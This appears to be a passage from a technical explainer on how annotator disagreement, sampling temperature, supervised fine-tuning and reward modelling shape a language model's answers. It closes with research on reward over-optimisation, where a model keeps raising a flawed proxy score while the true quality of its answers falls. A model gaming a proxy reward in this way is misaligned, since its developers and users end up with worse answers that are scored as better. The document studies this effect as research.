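In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement between annotators is just noise. For each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, they asked 50 people to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people differed only through noise, their ratings should form a single cluster around the right answer. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed two substantial clusters, and allowing for more than one cluster generally improved predictions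 of held-out ratings. For one pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

In a second experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should spread the ratings out rather than split them into clusters, and the evidence for clusters was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

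Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that models trained on one label per pair didn't reproduce the spread of human ratings. This fits the earlier derivation, because most such datasets contain only a consensus label drawn from several judgements, so the model can't learn the spread from them.

Annotators can also disagree when only one answer is acceptable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task on which annotators disagreed although usually only one label was correct. They had trouble imagining a scenario other than the one that first came to mind. A developer who treated every minority answer as a legitimate viewpoint would have kept many plain errors.

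Annotators also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with the same tendencies would contradict each other as often as each contradicts themselves. Developers can measure this inconsistency by giving annotators the same prompt twice. If two people disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with their own earlier answers, there is little reason to look for a difference in values.

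### Safety judgements by models and people

Models also disagree when they act as annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, judge whether responses about drugs and weapons were safe. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both came from the same family. When a developer uses a model to filter candidate responses, choosing a different judge could change a substantial part of the dataset. The researchers expect people to disagree even more, but they infer this from earlier work rather than from having people label the same items.

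They then looked for the causes of disagreement in a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each person, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted which conversations the person would call unsafe, and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people marked conversations unsafe because the user's message was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the guidelines didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

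Age groups also differed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age causes the difference, and they note that ambiguity and values are hard to separate. A clearer guideline on changing the subject would have to favour one group's view of a safe reply.

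The usual remedy is to keep the majority's label, which treats all disagreements alike. This can remove mistakes, but it also removes the judgements of smaller groups. Most of the demographic groups judged some replies unsafe that the overall majority called safe, and a model trained on the majority's labels could not learn this.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the sampling temperature has much the same effect as a vote, without changing the labels. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results. If we treat each response to Question 1 as a single choice, the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the value rises from 0.84 to 0.94. On Question 2, the correct answer's share falls from 0.30 to 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16. As the temperature approaches zero,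 the most common answer gets all the probability.

| Temperature | Value on Question 1 | Value on Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat its best annotator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat that annotator. If three annotators each get a different third of the questions wrong, each scores 2/3, and so does a model that perfectly copies their average. But two of the three are right on every question, so a model that follows the majority scores 1.

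"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. Small language models learned to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and results as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them at any temperature.

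The gains came largely from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may make mostly reasonable moves and then lose the game through one blunder. If players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

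Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest group's games were too uniform for this to work. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated one who makes random errors. The stronger groups' moves did vary less in positions that occurred often. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it rests on three models and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

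Abreu and colleagues controlled the errors directly. In one experiment, 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. As with scattered labelling errors, a model can give the right answer even when only a small share of the labels are correct, but a widely shared misconception can lead it to give the wrong one, as in Question 2.

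Free text adds another complication because people can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose 60% of annotators answer a question correctly, but their answers begin with six different words, each used by 10% of all annotators. The other 40% give the same wrong answer in the same words. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely first word, which belongs to the wrong answer. At temperature 1, it would be right 60% of the time. Chess moves and multiple-choice answers don't have this problem.

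Voting therefore works best when a question has a definite answer and either most annotators know it or those who don't make different mistakes. It can't identify a minority of experts, and on the Cambridge question it would give everyone the time for whichever city more annotators had in mind. Developers often apply one temperature to all prompts, so the setting that helps with Question 1 does harm on Question 2.

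### When the answers should vary

For some requests, such as simulated survey answers or a range of story ideas, users need variety. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied how current training affects such uses. It compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt, such as predicting a person's opinions from their earlier answers.

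Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. But on eight ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The instruction-tuned models seem to have become better at finding a single right answer and worse at adjusting to a particular person or source. We can't attribute all of this to SFT, because developers usually add reward-based training before they release such models.

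Spectrum Tuning is a way of fine-tuning a base model to do better on these tasks. The training data comes from more than 40 sources, including surveys, ratings by individuals, poems in a given format and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence starts with a description of a task, z, followed by a series of examples in random order. An example may have an input x, such as a survey question, and always has an output y, such as one respondent's answer. The loss counts only the outputs:

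$$L = -\sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

The model has only the description and the first input when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over the suitable answers in the right proportions. It can use earlier outputs to predict later ones, for example by narrowing its predictions to one respondent's views. The software leaves the description out of 20% of sequences, and in those it excludes the first output from the loss. Training makes only one pass through the data, because repeated passes would make the model more likely to memorise particular outputs instead of learning the distribution.

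The researchers then tested the models on tasks from sources they hadn't trained on. In one test, each model was given only a description and produced 100 answers to each of 22 requests whose answers a program could check. On average, the models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for the instruction-tuned models and 5.8 for the base models. The instruction-tuned models mostly repeated themselves, while most of the base models' answers were invalid.

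Spectrum Tuning also brought the models closer to target distributions, such as the spread of answers to opinion surveys. It improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and did worse in one. The instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the base models on every dataset.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the data rather than the unusual format. When the researchers counted only the first output in each sequence, which is close to ordinary SFT, the models matched target distributions just as well (an average divergence of 0.067 against 0.069) and gave slightly more valid answers from a description alone. They did worse when they had examples but no description, giving 33.0 different valid answers instead of 42.1. Ordinary SFT can thus teach a model to vary its answers if the labels vary, as Skobelev and colleagues also found with survey data. However, the method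 produces models that perform about as well as base models on general tests and worse than instruction-tuned ones, and that often ignore instructions such as a limit of five words.

A developer who has only one label per prompt might ask a model to predict where people would disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses. It compares reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model estimated what percentage of annotators would apply a label.

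On items that had split the annotators, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the truth than the ordinary chat models' in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Reasoning itself was probably not the cause, because the chat models' estimates improved in 70% of comparisons when they wrote out their reasoning first. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models' responses usually rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' responses took account of people's different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer makes this assumption more likely.

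The same experiments show the value of collecting several human labels per item. On four of the five datasets, a much smaller model fine-tuned on such labels estimated the split on contested items better than any of the large models did.

### Telling the model who is answering

If the dataset records who wrote each label, a developer can identify the annotator in the prompt instead of choosing between the average and the majority. The model then learns f_a(y|x), how annotator a answers, and the developer chooses which annotator it should imitate in use. Suppose the 30% of annotators who answer Question 2 correctly are the same people who get similar questions right. A perfect copy of one of them would score 1, compared with 0.30 for the average and 0 for a majority vote.

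Naming the annotator also helps when people differ in taste. Suppose 60% of users want brief answers, 40% want detailed ones, and an answer in the wrong style is useless to them. If the labels have the same proportions, a model that copies them perfectly gives the right style with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training on the majority label raises this to 0.60, but users who want detail then never get it, instead of getting it 40% of the time. A model given each user's preferred style can satisfy everyone.

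This requires data that links each label to its author. Plank urges researchers to release individual annotators' labels, with background information where they can do so responsibly, rather than only the majority's choice. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, examined how much such data reveals about a person. They used two datasets in which the same four people judged pairs of sentences and explained their judgements. In one dataset, a classifier identified the author from a single judgement and explanation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it used the average of 50 judgements and explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

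Chen and colleagues then tried to make models imitate each person. Prompting with 50 of the person's past answers, or with a written profile based on them, gave weak and unstable results. Fine-tuning a separate set of added weights for each person worked better. The best method then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the person's own answer to another annotator's answer to the same question, even though both were valid. The experiments had only four annotators per dataset, so it is unclear how well this would work for a large workforce. Most instruction datasets would also need far more labels per person than they now have.

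Describing annotators by age, gender or nationality needs less data about each person, but it predicts individual judgements poorly. Xu and Jurgens report that adding demographic information often brings limited gains, and that in one study moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Skobelev and colleagues' success with naming a demographic group in each prompt is compatible with this, because they aimed to predict the spread of the group's answers. A model can predict that spread accurately while predicting individual members' answers poorly.

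Even a person's own earlier answers leave a lot of uncertainty about how they will answer other questions. When Sorensen and colleagues had Gemma use such answers to predict individuals' responses to the World Values Survey, it was right 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% as a base model and 40.4% after instruction tuning. The models differed more in confidence. The Spectrum-tuned model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 26%, while the instruction-tuned one gave it about 2%, because it was often nearly certain of a different answer. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this matters for models that act on a user's behalf, since a model that estimates its own uncertainty realistically can ask the user before it acts.

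## How a reward model corrects the label distribution

Voting and low temperatures favour the most common response, so they can't help on Question 2, where most annotators are wrong. A developer there needs evidence of how good responses are, as well as how common they are. Evidence of quality usually comes from a reward model, which learns from comparisons to score responses. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

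Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe SFT as copying behaviour and reward modelling as inferring the goal behind it. A model fine-tuned on good summaries imitates them without any definition of a good summary. Reward modelling is an attempt to learn that definition. It assumes that a single number can express how well a response serves the user, and that a neural network can learn to estimate that number.

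### How comparisons become scores

The procedure starts with a model that has already gone through SFT. The developer samples two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator judges which is better. OpenAI had the InstructGPT contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rate how much better the chosen one was. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the project, counts more than 1.4 million of these comparisons but only 27,540 written labels.

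The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

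Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues explain the formula by supposing that an annotator perceives each response's score with some random error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula also predicts that if annotators prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

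For each comparison, with y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the other, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The reward model is also trained by maximum likelihood, but on judgements instead of responses. If a share p of annotators prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is lowest when y₁'s score exceeds y₂'s by log(p/(1 − p)), and the reward model then predicts exactly that share. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written labels averaged 0.

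The last step trains the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. The SFT model usually serves as this starting point, called the reference model or π_ref. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model saw in training.

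OpenAI and Meta pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model writes responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then adjusts the language model in small steps, making responses more likely if they scored better than expected and less likely if they scored worse.

### The solution reweights the labels

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy

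$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this for r turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

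The first term doesn't depend on π, the policy being trained, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

If SFT has copied the labels perfectly, π_ref is the label distribution. The solution then multiplies each response's share of the labels by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and rescales the results. If the scores equal the true values in the running example and β is 0.25, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for a response worth 1, 24.5 for one worth 0.8, and 1 for one worth 0.

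| Question | Response | Share of labels | Factor | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and correct | 60% | 54.6 | 32.8 | 81.5% |
| 1 | Correct but padded | 30% | 24.5 | 7.4 | 18.3% |
| 1 | Wrong | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | Correct | 30% | 54.6 | 16.4 | 95.9% |
| 2 | Common misconception | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 4.1% |

The model's value rises from 0.84 to 0.96 on Question 1 and from 0.30 to 0.96 on Question 2. Question 2 improves so much because the factor depends on how good an answer is, not on how many people gave it. The misconception starts ahead by 7 to 3 and ends behind by about 23 to 1. At this β, a correct answer needs only 1.8% of the labels to become more likely than a worthless alternative.

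A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. SFT's tendency to cover every label is therefore useful here. It makes the model copy the misconception, but it also gives the minority's correct answer some probability, which the reward model can then raise. The penalty uses the reverse divergence, so it stays small when the new policy stops producing the bad labels.

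The size of β determines how far the correction goes.

| β | Value on Question 1 | Value on Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In this example, a smaller β is always better because the scores are accurate. When scores are inaccurate, a smaller β also gives their errors more influence. Only the ratio of score to β matters, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main models, and Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones.

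The same formula shows why a low temperature fails on Question 2. If we treat each response as a single choice, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to using the formula with β = 1 and the logarithm of the response's probability as its score. That score measures popularity, so the reweighting favours the misconception.

A reward model can also correct copying errors, because the formula applies to whatever the reference model does. The imperfect copy that answered Question 1 wrongly 20% of the time had a value of 0.74, and the reward model raises this to 0.95 with β at 0.25.

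### Variety where answers are equally good

Responses with equal scores get the same factor and keep their original proportions. Reward training should therefore make a model's answers more uniform when one answer is clearly best, but preserve the variety among equally good poems. Meta's researchers observed something like this when they gave successive versions of their chat model ten factual and ten creative prompts, and drew 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. As reward training progressed, the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual prompts, even at higher temperatures. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still produced more variety, much as it had after SFT alone.

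This test is small, and real training only approximates the exact solution. Still, it suggests that reward training can partly solve the problem of choosing one temperature for all prompts, since the model's output distribution becomes sharper for some prompts than for others.

### Filtering samples and training on them

A developer can get a similar effect without reinforcement learning by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. On Question 2, the best of nine samples is wrong only if all nine are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. This brings the value to 0.96, the same as reweighting with β = 0.25.

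Meta trained the earlier versions of its chat model this way. The largest model generated several responses to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest became the label for another round of SFT, much as in NVIDIA's chat data. The third version was trained only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem.

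Filtering can't move a model as far as reinforcement learning can. Stiennon and colleagues note that keeping the best of N samples produces a policy whose divergence from the original is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.2 for 512 samples. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model reached a divergence of 14 through PPO. Matching that by filtering would take more than three million samples per prompt.

A divergence of 14 can come from small changes to each token's probability, because they add up over a long response. In a 40-token summary, each token needs to be only about 1.4 times as likely as before, on average. The SFT model may almost never have written the resulting summary, even though each token was fairly likely given the ones before it. This helps explain how a model can write better responses than any in its instruction dataset.

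### What comparisons add

The correction on Question 2 depends on accurate scores. People who mostly write the wrong answer may still be able to provide them, because judging an answer can be easier than writing one. Someone who would have written that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer may read the explanation about the tilt, remember that Australia has summer in December, and realise that distance can't be the cause.

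*Llama 2* makes a similar argument, comparing judging responses to appreciating art, which people can do without being accomplished artists. It also suggests that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when comparing responses than when writing them.

That suggestion is plausible, but Meta didn't test it by measuring both kinds of consistency. Comparisons are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 73% of them. In the Reddit experiment, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. Removing the comparisons in which labelers had little confidence made the reward model worse, which suggests that fitting one set of scores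 to many comparisons averages out some of the noise.

Comparisons also cover the model's own mistakes, which correct labels leave out. When the developer samples two solutions to 17 × 24 and one contains the wrong product 64, an annotator can mark that solution as worse. The mistakes change as the model improves, so the developer needs new comparisons. Meta collected them in weekly batches, using its latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data.

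Unlike a label, a comparison also identifies a worse response, so the reward model can learn which kinds of difference matter. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, which changes few words but makes the summary false. Their larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, it preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84% of the time.

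Likelihood was a much poorer guide to quality. When people compared two summaries from models trained with feedback, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the SFT model no more than half the time. Using a larger SFT model didn't reliably help. The reward model gave the preferred summary the higher score in 62% of these pairs, which is better than chance but much less accurate than the scores in the running example.

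### The Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues showed early on that this procedure could produce better text than the labels. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had produced summaries that labelers liked but researchers considered fairly poor, because the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and checked throughout that labelers and researchers agreed on what made a good summary.

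They gave three reasons why maximum likelihood training on human summaries doesn't produce the best summaries. It treats all errors equally and imitates poor labels, as described earlier, and a model's own text can drift away from the text it was trained on. Comparing summaries sampled from the model addresses all three problems, because people judge what the model writes and can penalise the errors that matter to them.

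The dataset contained 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by its poster. OpenAI fine-tuned models on these summaries, collected almost 65,000 comparisons, and then trained with PPO. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained with SFT alone.

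A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would score 50% on this test, because its summaries would be indistinguishable from theirs as a group. The large SFT model fell somewhat short of its labels, while the small feedback model clearly surpassed them. Ratings on the seven-point scale show the same pattern, with the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model getting the top score 45% of the time, about twice as often as the labels or the SFT model of the same size.

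Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. The researchers adjusted for length by fitting a regression that predicted people's choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then setting the lengths equal. This lowered the feedback models' results by about 5 points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. At that model size, length explained about a third of the difference between the feedback model and the SFT model.

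The experiment doesn't establish that comparisons are a better use of annotators' time than written labels. The comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours, whereas the SFT labels were summaries that Reddit users had already written. A fair test would fine-tune a model on excellent summaries that the same labelers had spent as long writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a baseline was too expensive. The difference between 61% and 43% therefore combines the effects of the reward model and of more carefully collected data.

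The researchers also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers rated the reference summaries, which are the labels in this dataset, lower than the first three sentences of each article, with averages of 5.54 and 6.23 out of 7. Adjusting for length reduced the opening sentences' score to 5.68, still slightly above the reference summaries. The researchers read 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

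The likely cause is that the reference summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who had seen the headline. The dataset leaves out the headlines, so a model trained on these labels learns to state facts that aren't in its prompt. The Reddit feedback model wasn't trained on news summaries, but its summaries were almost as good as those of a model of the same size that was, and about half as long.

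### Reward training for general assistants

InstructGPT applied the same procedure to the wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, went through SFT on the contractors' demonstrations and then reward training. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred its outputs to those of an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of the contractors who had.

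Contractors wrote these demonstrations specifically for training, so they were closer to what OpenAI wanted than summaries found on Reddit. That makes the result better evidence that reward training adds something to imitation of purpose-written examples. But the reward-trained model also had extra human data, the contractors' rankings. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole second stage, including this data, and can't isolate the effect of changing the training objective.

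Ouyang and colleagues also found that a model's responses can improve even as the model gets worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. They ran SFT for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The held-out loss started to rise after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The researchers therefore used the reward scores to choose the final SFT model.

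The rising loss means the model matched the label distribution less closely, even as people liked its responses more. This may be because extra passes make a model more confident in its most likely responses. It would then have a high loss on any label it considers unlikely, but would also produce fewer of the annotators' rarer mistakes, as it would at a low temperature. Ouyang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their finding shows that a developer who chooses the model with the lowest loss may not get the one people prefer.

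Reward training also made the models somewhat worse than the original GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI largely fixed this by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without this term, so maximum likelihood remained useful even during the stage meant to improve on it.

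*Llama 2* reports that Meta's team got better results from a much smaller number of carefully written examples than from millions of examples in public instruction datasets. The team then examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' responses with samples from the SFT model. The researchers were surprised to find that the model's samples were often as good, so they shifted more of their annotation budget from writing responses to comparing them.

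The report gives no score for this check, and 180 examples is a small number for a general assistant. But the decision makes sense if the samples really were that good, because there would have been little copying error left for more labels of the same quality to remove.

Meta's researchers also plotted how reward scores changed over successive versions of the model. The lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared and the whole distribution shifted upwards. The formula predicts this pattern because it reduces the probability of a bad response far more than that of a slightly inferior one. On Question 1, it almost eliminates the wrong answer but only reduces the padded one from 30% to 18%. The model is trained directly to raise these scores, so the plot alone is weak evidence of real improvement. In Meta's human evaluations, the final models were broadly competitive with the version of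 ChatGPT available at the time.

### Why not train on the comparisons directly?

The exact solution suggests a shortcut. For two responses to the same prompt, log Z(x) cancels, so the difference in their scores is

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which followed SFT in Olmo 3's training, substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model being trained in place of π_r. It fits the model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and needs no new samples.

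*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the longer route often works better. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to score more sampled responses doesn't add any human judgements. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the language model and the reward model can express exactly the same preferences.

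They then compared the two routes on Reddit summaries, using the open Pythia models. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons and training algorithm, DPO. The direct route applied DPO to the comparisons themselves. The longer route trained a reward model on them, drew 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the advantage stayed about the same as the researchers varied the amount of data.

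The baseline in this experiment had already gone through SFT and learned from the comparisons, so the 10 to 12 points measure the benefit of fitting scores first, not the advantage of reward training over SFT.

Several common explanations didn't account for the difference. Both routes had the same penalty for departing from the reference model, so the penalty couldn't be the reason. A second pass through the human comparisons didn't close the gap. If the extra samples had only made training easier, more of them should have helped, but almost tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. The advantage also remained when all the training comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so it didn't depend on the reward model seeing more varied data.

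Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good responses are often easier to recognise than to produce. In their maze example, a model can judge a route by checking whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but to find its way from anywhere in the maze it needs the best direction at every point. If the rule for judging is simpler, a network can learn it accurately from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that do well by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

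Some of their evidence supports this. On new comparisons, a reward model that scored whole summaries was more accurate than one that computed its score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as DPO does. A reward model much smaller than the language model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

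The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, the researchers first asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. The longer route then gained about one percentage point at most. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match those of a reference summary. To judge by this measure without seeing the reference, a model has to know what the reference contains, in which case it could write the reference itself. The longer route gave no improvement here. Another pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the model could still improve.

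The two-word test is less convincing by itself, because such short summaries leave little room for one method to do better than another. The ROUGE-L test doesn't have that weakness, and together they make the explanation credible for summarisation, though not established for other tasks. Judging advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, for example, may take as much skill as giving it, in which case fitting scores first should have less of an advantage. The researchers also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, since these would eventually show the model what to write in every situation, but they saw no sign of this with the data they had.

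## How reward models inherit error and disagreement

Reward training made the correct answer to Question 2 more likely only because the scores were accurate. If the judges also believe that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, the misconception gets a score of 1 and the correct explanation a score of 0. With β at 0.25, the formula then multiplies the misconception's share by 54.6, and the correct answer falls from 30% to 0.8%. SFT would have left it at 30%, so the model is much less accurate than its labels.

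This can happen even when some judges are right. Suppose 70% of them prefer the misconception, the same proportion that wrote it. The reward model learns a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and at the same β the misconception's odds over the correct answer grow from 7:3 to about 69:1. The correct answer becomes more likely than the misconception only if more than 55% of judges prefer it. Since 30% of judges would have written the correct answer themselves, over a third of the others have to recognise it when they see it.

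### Higher scores, worse answers

A reward model that scores most answers accurately can still do damage through one mistake. Suppose it has learned to score longer answers higher, so it gives the padded answer to Question 1 a score of 1.2 instead of 0.8. Its other two scores are accurate.

| β | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
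| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Near 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The true value of the model's answers rises at first, because the wrong answer disappears. It then falls, because the padded answer replaces the short one, and the model ends up worse than it was after SFT. The reward model's average score rises throughout. Researchers call the second phase over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

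Tracing this curve for a real model requires knowing the true value of thousands of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to compare pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose and later declined.

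They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for keeping the best of n samples and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone by twice that distance (four times the divergence). Under reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

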